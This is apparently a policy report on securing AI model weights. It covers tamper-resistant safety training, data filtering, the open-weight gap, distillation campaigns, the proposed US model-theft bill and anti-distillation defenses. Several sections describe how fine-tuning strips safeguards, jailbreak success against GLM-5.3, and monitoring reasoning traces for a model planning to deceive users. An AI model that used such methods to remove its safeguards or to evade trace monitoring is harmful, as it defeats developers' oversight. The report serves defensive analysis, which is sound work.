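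PATCHER alternates between two stages. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several hundred steps and records how far each weight has moved. It then trains the original to give safe answers even with those movements added to its weights. In this second stage it minimizes

*w* × *S*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *w*) × *S*(*θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *δ* for the movement that the simulated attack caused, and *S* for how poorly the model predicts safe answers, so that lower is better. The first term makes the model safe after an attack and the second makes it safe before one. The number *w* sets the balance and was 0.5 in the main experiments. Simulating a new attack for every training step would cost too much, so PATCHER reuses each *δ* for up to 1,000 steps.

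In the main test, the researchers attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights, using harmful examples from the collection PATCHER had trained against, but not the same ones. With ordinary safety training, the attacked model gave fully harmful answers to 56% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set, compared with 18% with PATCHER. On two other sets of requests, PATCHER reduced the rate by a little over half.

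The benefit was much smaller when the attack data came from an unfamiliar dataset. The AdvBench rate was then 76% after ordinary safety training and 71% with PATCHER. The protection also weakened as the attack data grew. The standard attack used 1,000 examples, 800 of them harmless mathematics problems, while Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples, all harmful. PATCHER was not among the six defenses they tested, so it has not yet been tested against the kind of attack that eroded those defenses.

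PATCHER still improves on the older defenses in its own comparison, and it did not make the model noticeably worse at learning harmless tasks. It takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training, which a large developer could manage. But it depends on correctly guessing what data an attacker will choose, so it is not a substitute for keeping the weights closed.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them too much trouble. By their reading of the literature, developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

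### Filtering the training data

Refusal training makes a model decline to give dangerous information, but the information remains in its weights. A developer can instead try to keep it out by filtering the training data. Before training begins, software removes documents that contain dangerous material, such as technical details about biological weapons. Someone who later strips away the model's refusals will get little of this information from it and will have to supply what is missing.

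In biology, filtering training data has held up better than refusal training. Casper and colleagues describe several experiments in which filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one 2025 experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the resulting model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Some of these researchers also worked on that experiment, so their assessment is not entirely independent.

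A separate team, however, found that the filtering it tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. The details of the filter may explain the different results, but comparison is difficult because developers often don't publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but it works poorly for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language.

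A filtered model can also get the missing information by reading. The biology model from the 2025 experiment answered dangerous questions well when given a relevant textbook or paper, and many models can now search the web. An expert would probably know which paper to look for, and a novice might not, but nobody seems to have tested whether a filtered model would know.

Even resistance to thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data could be harder, although it is unclear how much that would slow anyone down.

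Filtering also has drawbacks. The inexpensive filter removed many harmless documents too, and a developer may discover a mistake only after a long and expensive training run. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

### A technique borrowed from property protection

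Some of the mathematics behind tamper resistance comes from attempts to protect models as property. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning, which trains a model to work on data covered by the customer's license and to fail on other data. For example, a company could license an image classifier for one factory's products and prevent the buyer from using it at another factory.

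Slightly simplified, the training minimizes

*A* − min(*β*, *α* × *U* × *D*)

*A* is the model's error on authorized data, and keeping it small keeps the product useful to the paying customer. *U* is the error on unauthorized data, which training pushes up because the formula subtracts it. *D* measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of data internally, and multiplying by it rewards the model for separating them. *α* sets how much the unauthorized part matters, and *β* caps how much that part can lower the total. Without the cap, training could lower the total indefinitely by raising the unauthorized error, and would neglect the authorized data.

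Suppose *A* is 0.2, *D* is 1, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 1. If the unauthorized error rises from 2 to 8, the total falls from 0 to −0.6, and the training has made progress. Once the error passes 10, the subtracted part stays at 1, so increasing the error further doesn't lower the total.

To apply the original method to safety, one can treat harmless requests as the authorized data and harmful requests as the unauthorized data. But the method only makes the delivered model fail on unauthorized data, and a person with the weights can train it further. *SOPHON* (Deng et al., 2024) addresses this by simulating later fine-tuning during training, with the aim of making the model hard to adapt to tasks its owner has restricted.

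RepNoise, a 2024 defense for language models, has a similar structure. Zloczower and colleagues describe this type of defense as preserving useful behavior, subtracting the error on harmful answers, and adding a term that removes useful structure from the model's internal response to harmful text. RepNoise does the last part by making that response resemble random noise, and it measures the resemblance with a statistic that non-transferable learning also uses for *D*. Later researchers found that changing ordinary details of the attack, such as the random starting point or the training schedule, overturned the conclusions of RepNoise's original evaluation.

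Because of this overlap, a vendor could develop this kind of lock to enforce licences and then use it for safety, or the reverse. A lock against every unlicensed use would restrict more than a lock against harmful requests, since it would also stop a hospital without a licence from adapting the model to its medical notes. Neither lock is yet strong enough to rely on once the weights are public.

### How far behind open-weight models are

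Closed weights protect the public less if a criminal can download an open-weight model that is almost as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

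The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found that the gap averaged four months from January to late May 2026.

In cybersecurity, the gap seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

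| Source | Abilities compared | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the cybersecurity estimate to 16 October 2026, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have narrowed since. All the figures also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the best existing model is probably larger.

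The gap between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model limits *H*, the harm that the lock prevents. Suppose criminals with an unlocked copy of a new model would do $12 million of damage a year (an invented figure). If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after six months, keeping the first model closed prevents only about $6 million of damage, because criminals can use the open one from then on.

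A six-month delay can still be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

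GLM-5.3 was then released with similarly strong abilities and weights that anyone could download. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while none of the same attacks succeeded against the Claude models that had safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison calls for a little caution. But an evaluation of the previous version also suggests weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

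When one developer keeps its weights closed, defenders therefore get months to fix vulnerable software. If nobody fixes it in that time, most of the damage is delayed rather than prevented. The delay also depends on other developers. Defenders would get no head start if all the leading companies released their weights immediately, and they may get a shorter one if rivals use a closed model's outputs to copy it.

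### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that keeping weights closed prevents useful inspection as well as misuse. The tamper-resistance experiments, for example, required weights that researchers could download, alter and attack. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time.

The AI Frontiers commentary argues more broadly that access to the weights lets regulators and customers look for hidden faults before relying on a model, and lets specialists adapt it to their own field. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A business can also run the model on its own computers, so private data never reaches the developer. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists similar benefits from AISI's assessment, including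 that the provider cannot change the model or switch it off. AISI also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" and wanted governments to weigh that risk against the benefits.

The commentary mainly argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is reliable evidence of an unacceptable risk that governments cannot reduce at lower cost. It also raises the concern that closing models will leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Others can help reduce the harm too. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the materials used in weapons.

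The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar position in July 2024. It concluded in a report that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for growing risks and prepare to act. President Biden had ordered the report in 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

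The NTIA's conclusion was about the models of its day and is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the best models and open-weight models has not changed much since then. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released a week before the report, was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. But the best models have become more capable, and so have the open-weight models a few months behind them. The AI Frontiers commentary's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages is also hard to maintain after Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, at least for cyberattacks.

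Özcan and colleagues object to the burden of proof itself, because a release is permanent and a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it too late to act. They propose deciding case by case, with more openness for models whose developers have shown that the risks are manageable. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, so the developer can see how a limited group uses it before making the weights public.

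Both sides would accept outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision. They disagree mainly about what to do when the evaluation is inconclusive. In that situation, it matters what people can already download. If a new model is no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, keeping its weights closed prevents little harm, and researchers still lose access. If it is much more dangerous, caution is easier to justify, because a mistaken release could do irreversible harm, while a mistaken delay can end at any time.

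### When the vendor's interest helps

A vendor's decision to release or withhold weights may have little to do with preventing harmful modification. Moonshot, for example, had a commercial reason to release weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. With the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines, which would let Moonshot compete with American developers far beyond its own capacity. A company in this position may lose more money than it gains by keeping its weights closed.

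A developer that depends on subscriptions has the opposite incentive. A thief could use the weights to undercut the developer, so the developer has reason to encrypt them, limit which employees can access them and watch for unusually large transfers. These measures work equally well against a criminal who wants to remove the safeguards, since both thieves need the weights. In terms of the two decision rules, the security that protects the developer's revenue, *R*, also prevents harm to the public, *H*.

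A developer will spend only as much to protect its weights as their theft would cost the company. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights and used them quietly for cyberattacks might not take any of the developer's customers, so the developer could lose little even if the public were badly harmed. The commercial incentive also weakens once a better model replaces the old one, because the old weights then earn much less, but someone who steals them can still remove the safeguards.

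## Protecting models from being copied by rivals

A rival can copy much of what a closed model does by signing up as a customer and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the rival needs only the answers, which the developer sells.

### Why copying threatens a closed-weight business

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission.

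In the usual method, the copier trains a "student" model to predict the "teacher" model's text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, describe training that reduces the student's average error:

*E* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the student assigned to each token the teacher generated. A token assigned a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum of errors, while one assigned 0.5 adds 0.7. The copier needs only the teacher's text.

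The most useful text for training a student model is the teacher model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. A student given only the answer to a mathematics problem has to work out the method itself. A trace shows how the teacher divided up the problem, what it tried and where it corrected itself.

A developer has to recover the cost of a model before customers move to a rival. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month after running costs (invented figures). The developer needs almost seven months to recover its money. If a cheap copy takes most of its customers after four months, it will have recovered only $1.2 billion by then.

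Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes Representative Pat Harrigan as saying that a copier spends 5% to 10% as much as American companies. This is a politician's estimate, but the copier does avoid much of the research. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worry that less-safe copies could draw away customers and undercut their prices.

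The worry about rivals copying models is partly commercial and partly about safety. Preventing copying protects so much revenue that, under the vendor's decision rule, a developer would want to do it even if the copies were harmless. The safety argument therefore needs separate evidence.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

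| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with other customers' requests. The legal analysis site Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

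Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce reasoning traces for training. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. But OpenAI has made similar allegations about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. On 30 September, it also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

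Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). That averages about 27 exchanges a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily match. A cap on each account's use would have to be very low to stop this kind of copying.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the original three. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the advisory's unusually specific claims about which American models each company had copied. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

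None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's Commerce Ministry did, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

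On 21 July, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied an earlier accusation that the company's new Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to an original design, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). The next day, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, but did not explain how the government knew.

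*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports doubts from AI experts and from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days deserved a world record. The timing makes it hard to believe that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's public version. It doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers, or copying from older Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February.

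It is also unclear how much the copying helped. The September advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. But Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, had conceded in July that distillation could not account for K3's performance, though he also complained that open-weight models reduce the returns on leading ones. Both claims about distillation could be partly right, since a company can design a good model and still save months by training it on a rival's answers.

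### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It published no test results to support this. The White House has also warned that distillation could weaken safety features, according to NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

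Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training. They base this on two earlier studies, by Jahan and Sun and by Shi and colleagues. Their own experiments measure how well copies reason, so they add no evidence about how many harmful requests a copy will answer.

Some safeguards are likely to be lost in distillation. It does not copy a developer's filters and monitoring. A student could learn refusals from the teacher's answers, but a company that wants better coding will mostly ask about coding, so its student will see few refusals. The student may start with safeguards of its own, but these could weaken during training, as Hossain and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on harmless data.

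A copied model need not lose the original's safeguards, since the copier could collect refusals along with other answers or add its own safety training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write replies that avoided politically sensitive subjects, probably to train its own models to do the same. A company that copies a model's abilities can evidently also train its own models to follow the restrictions it cares about.

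To test the claim, researchers would train one of two identical models on a closed model's answers and the other on equally useful text from elsewhere, then give both the same harmful requests. Without such a comparison, they can't tell what caused a poor safety score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the dangerous requests in SaferAI's evaluation, and the September advisory accuses Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Z.ai may have distilled those models and also put little effort into safeguards, and researchers can't tell from the refusal rate alone which explains the result.

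Losing safeguards during distillation may not matter much for open-weight copies, since fine-tuning can remove any that remain. The more important effect is that copying may give open-weight models dangerous abilities sooner. In the earlier invented example, criminals with an unlocked model did $12 million of damage a year. If copying leads to the release of an equally capable open-weight model two months earlier, it adds about $2 million of damage.

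This argument from delay depends on how much time copying saves, not on what happens to refusals. Nobody outside the companies has measured the time savings well. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself gave a reason to doubt the argument in April, when he argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as companies got better at detecting and limiting distillation.

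### The White House memorandum

Kratsios signed a memorandum on distillation on 23 April 2026. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

The administration promised to share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, work with them on defenses, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memorandum also recognized that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

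*AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favors stronger action, points out that the memorandum named no specific penalties and did not address the connection between distillation and chips. A company needs advanced chips to train a student model on millions of answers, so IAPS wants the government to consider distillation when it decides on chip exports and foreign companies' use of rented chips.

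China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, notes that American companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had recently acknowledged building its latest product on an open-source model from China's Moonshot. Unlike the alleged distillation, this involved a model that Moonshot had chosen to release.

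### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is a U.S. House bill against the extraction of "key technical features" from closed-source American models. Representative Bill Huizenga, who also sponsored the Chip Security Act, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April.

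The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify which "entities of concern" had carried out extraction attacks and which businesses had supplied fraudulent accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later, update the assessment annually for three years, and keep a public list of attackers. A government committee would then vote on adding the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The president could also choose to freeze their property.

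Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that the assessments would be useful even if no sanctions follow. In spring 2026, most of the public evidence came from the companies that complained of copying, and it did not show how much any particular Chinese company relied on distillation. A government assessment could fill that gap if officials published enough of their evidence.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado doubts that the bill would ensure this. She supports the bill but expects the public list to be based largely on AI companies' own disclosures, so she wants a published summary of the evidence against each company the government names.

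Maldonado also thinks the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of a developer's terms of service. Companies write these terms themselves, change them often and use them to forbid some harmless activities. There is a practical reason to rely on contracts, since several experts in Shen's report pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. But relying on them means a private company could widen what counts as an extraction attack by rewriting its terms.

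The sanctions target foreign entities of concern, so an American university would probably not be listed. But researchers or their lawyers may avoid anything that resembles an extraction attack. One example is the experiment that would show whether copies lose their safeguards, which involves distilling a closed model and could breach the developer's terms. Maldonado recommends defining the offense as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and explicitly protecting academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing.

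A narrower definition would still cover the conduct Anthropic described in February, which involved thousands of fraudulent accounts. It would therefore keep most of the bill's intended effect while removing much of the risk to research.

In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031. Just Security thought that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill, as sponsors of the Chip Security Act had also chosen to do with theirs. The model theft bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

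A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, announced in October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on. Its definition could be better than one tied to companies' terms.

### What the defenses cost

Technical defenses against copying differ in how much they interfere with checking a model's behavior.

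| Defense | What outsiders lose | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Quick or anonymous access | Some customers |
| Hiding the reasoning trace | The whole trace | Nothing |
| Summarizing the trace | Detail and exact wording | Nothing |
| Deleting sentences from a finished trace | The deleted steps | Nothing, if it keeps the original |
| Changing words as the model writes | Some readability | The same readability |

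Account checks do not change the text a model produces. Anthropic, for example, uses automated classifiers to look for coordinated activity across accounts. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

Copiers are difficult to tell from other heavy users. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that large business customers can produce some of the same signals as copiers, so a developer has to compare identities, payments and patterns of use as well as volume. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

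Safety researchers may look suspicious too, because someone testing a safeguard might send thousands of slight variations of the same request, much as a copier would. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programs because these were among the routes copiers exploited most often. These checks may delay honest researchers, and contract terms can restrict their work further. But researchers who pass the checks still see the same output as any other customer, and the checks make it harder for criminals to use the model anonymously.

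Developers could detect more copying by sharing information, since a proxy network may use several companies' models. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this sharing, and recommends official guidance allowing companies to exchange narrow security information. This would not reduce outside researchers' access unless companies wrongly flagged them, in which case several might block them at once.

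### Hidden and summarized reasoning

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the model's unaltered reasoning for signs that, for example, it was manipulating a user. That would require not training the model to make its trace more presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers the unfiltered text. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

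By 2026, the leading companies had compromised by giving customers a summary of a model's reasoning along with the full answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports this practice for GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

A developer that hides a model's reasoning trace from the public can still monitor it. If the model writes that it plans to deceive a user, the developer can read the plan and respond. Outside researchers, who can't see the trace, have to trust the developer to look for such plans and disclose them. Giving auditors the traces under a confidentiality agreement could restore some outside checking without exposing the traces to rivals who want to copy the model.

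A summary lets outsiders see some of what the trace contains, but Hartman and colleagues warn that summaries can leave out key steps or add claims the original doesn't support. If a summary of the reasoning behind a medical answer goes straight from the symptoms to the diagnosis, a reader can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out. A summary might also omit an odd sentence that would have alerted a safety researcher to a problem.

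### Text that teaches a copier less

A developer can instead publish the trace but change it so that a copier's model learns less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), adjusts the probabilities a language model uses to choose each token. ADS runs a small stand-in for the copier's model alongside the developer's model and shifts the probabilities toward tokens that are still plausible but make worse training material.

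The damage can be easy to see in a model's reasoning. In October 2026, Dao and colleagues reported that the ADS defense made a model switch languages while reasoning about an English question and write malformed fragments. Sometimes the reasoning became incoherent even though the final answer was correct, so a developer that checked only the answers would miss the damage. In separate tests, Hartman and colleagues found repeated and nonsensical words in ADS traces, such as "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber".

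Stronger versions also make the answers worse. Javaheri and colleagues used ADS at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They thought even the 10% loss was probably too large for a commercial product. They also found that some defenses that seem effective immediately after distillation fail once the copier trains the copied model further.

Dao and colleagues propose a gentler method, CALA. They leave the original model unchanged and train a small additional component, called an adapter, that corrects the scores from which the model chooses its next token:

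new score = original score + *δ* × correction

The developer sets *δ* anywhere from 0, which leaves the original model's output unchanged, to 1, which applies the full defense. Unlike ADS, CALA does not need to run a second model while answering customers.

Training the adapter involves two aims that can conflict: keeping the text close to the original, and making it harder to imitate. Each aim suggests a direction in which to change the adapter. CALA adds the two together after multiplying the anti-copying one by

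*λ* = max(0, *κ* − *overlap*)

Here *κ* is the minimum anti-copying pressure the developer wants, and *overlap* is how much of that pressure the quality aim already supplies. If *κ* is 1, for example, an overlap of 0.4 gives a *λ* of 0.6. If the quality aim works against the defense and the overlap is −0.5, *λ* rises to 1.5. If the overlap is 1.2, *λ* is zero and only the quality aim guides the change.

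In the team's tests, CALA substantially reduced what students learned while keeping the teacher's accuracy and fluency close to their original levels. The tests covered reasoning benchmarks, so they do not show whether the altered traces are still good enough to spot deception or other unsafe behavior.

Hartman and colleagues take a different approach with TARS, which deletes selected sentences after the model has finished writing. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the later reasoning. Many of them state a plan, express doubt or correct a mistake. TARS removes these types first, up to a limit the developer chooses, and leaves the final answer unchanged.

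The team tested whether students pick up a teacher's anchors by having a student and its teacher read the same 128 traces and measuring which sentences received the most attention in each model. After distillation, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on a general knowledge test. These increases are modest because the two rankings were already similar. But students trained on the shortened traces learned less, which is better evidence that the deletions work.

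The remaining text reads more naturally than an ADS trace, which could be a problem for safety. A reader can see that a garbled trace is unreliable, but may not notice that a fluent one is missing the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake." Plans, doubts and corrections are among the most useful parts of a trace for checking how a model reached its answer, and removing them could make the model look more certain than it was.

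The developer can avoid this problem in its own monitoring by keeping the original trace from before the deletions. ADS and CALA change the tokens as the model writes them, so there is no unaltered version to keep, and the developer's safety staff have to read the same altered text as everyone else. Altering only the customer's copy of a trace is therefore safer than changing how the model writes.

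The September advisory also recommended limiting the damage by altering responses only for suspected copiers. Developers would not tell those users, but would inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web points out that any customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it.

The exception for researchers works only if the developer knows who they are. A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account, perhaps to see what customers see, could receive altered answers and so report faults that the normal version doesn't have or miss ones that it does have.

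## How much of a device to lock

In 2016 the manufacturer TP-Link was locking all the software on its Wi-Fi routers to protect the few radio settings that could disturb an airport's weather radar. Tractor makers withheld repair tools because some of the tools could switch off emissions controls. Researchers in Poland reported that trains built by Newag stopped running after a rival workshop had serviced them. Each product had a function that needed protection, but the lock, which is alleged in Newag's case, covered much more.

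One can tell whether a lock is too wide by identifying the function that would be dangerous to change, listing everything the lock blocks, and checking which of those changes could affect that function. The vendor needs a separate reason for blocking the others.

### How a radio rule closed whole routers

Countries allow Wi-Fi on different frequencies and at different power levels. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016), by communications lawyers, explains that manufacturers build one model for many countries and set each device's country in software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, allows this if routers sold there are set to the US and users cannot readily change the setting.

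Airport weather radars share some 5 GHz frequencies with Wi-Fi. Before using one of these channels, a router must listen for radar and stay off the channel if it detects any. OpenWrt's *Country code for Wi-Fi operation*, written for users of a free replacement firmware, gives the listening time as 60 seconds. According to the FCC's 2014 summary of its new rules in the Federal Register, illegally modified devices that skipped this step were a major cause of interference with the radars.

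The rules required manufacturers to prevent software changes that would let a 5 GHz radio operate outside its certified limits. Manufacturers could choose the method but had to describe it when they applied for certification. The FCC also considered making each device transmit an identifying signal, which would have helped investigators find the source of interference without restricting the software. It decided the benefits did not clearly justify the cost.

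A year later, the FCC's *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2015) caused confusion by asking manufacturers how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". DD-WRT is free software that owners install in place of the manufacturer's firmware. Most of the document concerned radio settings, such as frequency, power and radar detection, but a manufacturer could easily take this question as an instruction to block DD-WRT altogether.

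FCC officials said they had not meant that, but they also said a manufacturer could comply by banning all software modifications. The rules therefore set a minimum for what a router had to block, but did not limit how much more a manufacturer could block.

The prpl Foundation's *FCC* (2015), a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes Kathy Giori, a product manager at the chip maker Qualcomm Atheros, as saying that locking the whole platform was the easiest way to comply. Eric Schultz, who worked for the foundation, an open-source group, explained that a manufacturer that wanted a narrower lock would have to rewrite drivers, redesign firmware and hope that the FCC approved the result, all for little commercial advantage. Under the vendor's decision rule, the narrow lock had a higher cost, *C*, and protected no extra revenue.

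When the FCC proposed similar requirements for more kinds of devices, it received thousands of comments, many from people worried about losing third-party firmware. Julius Knapp, the head of the FCC's engineering office, replied on 12 November 2015 in a post that Ronan (2015) copied to a mailing list as *FCC update re*. Knapp wrote that the FCC did not want to encourage manufacturers to prevent all modifications, and announced a clearer version of the guidance. Even so, TP-Link confirmed in March 2016 that it was locking the firmware in all its Wi-Fi routers, according to iFixit's *Linksys Won’t Lock Down WRT Routers*.

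### What TP-Link agreed to

In August 2016, TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation into a different problem, a country setting that let users exceed US power limits. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* places the violation in the 2.4 GHz band, which the weather radars do not use, although CommLawBlog describes the routers as 5 GHz models. Either way, blocking DD-WRT would not have solved the problem, because the setting was in TP-Link's own firmware. In other investigations, the FCC had also found certified devices whose design let users turn off radar detection.

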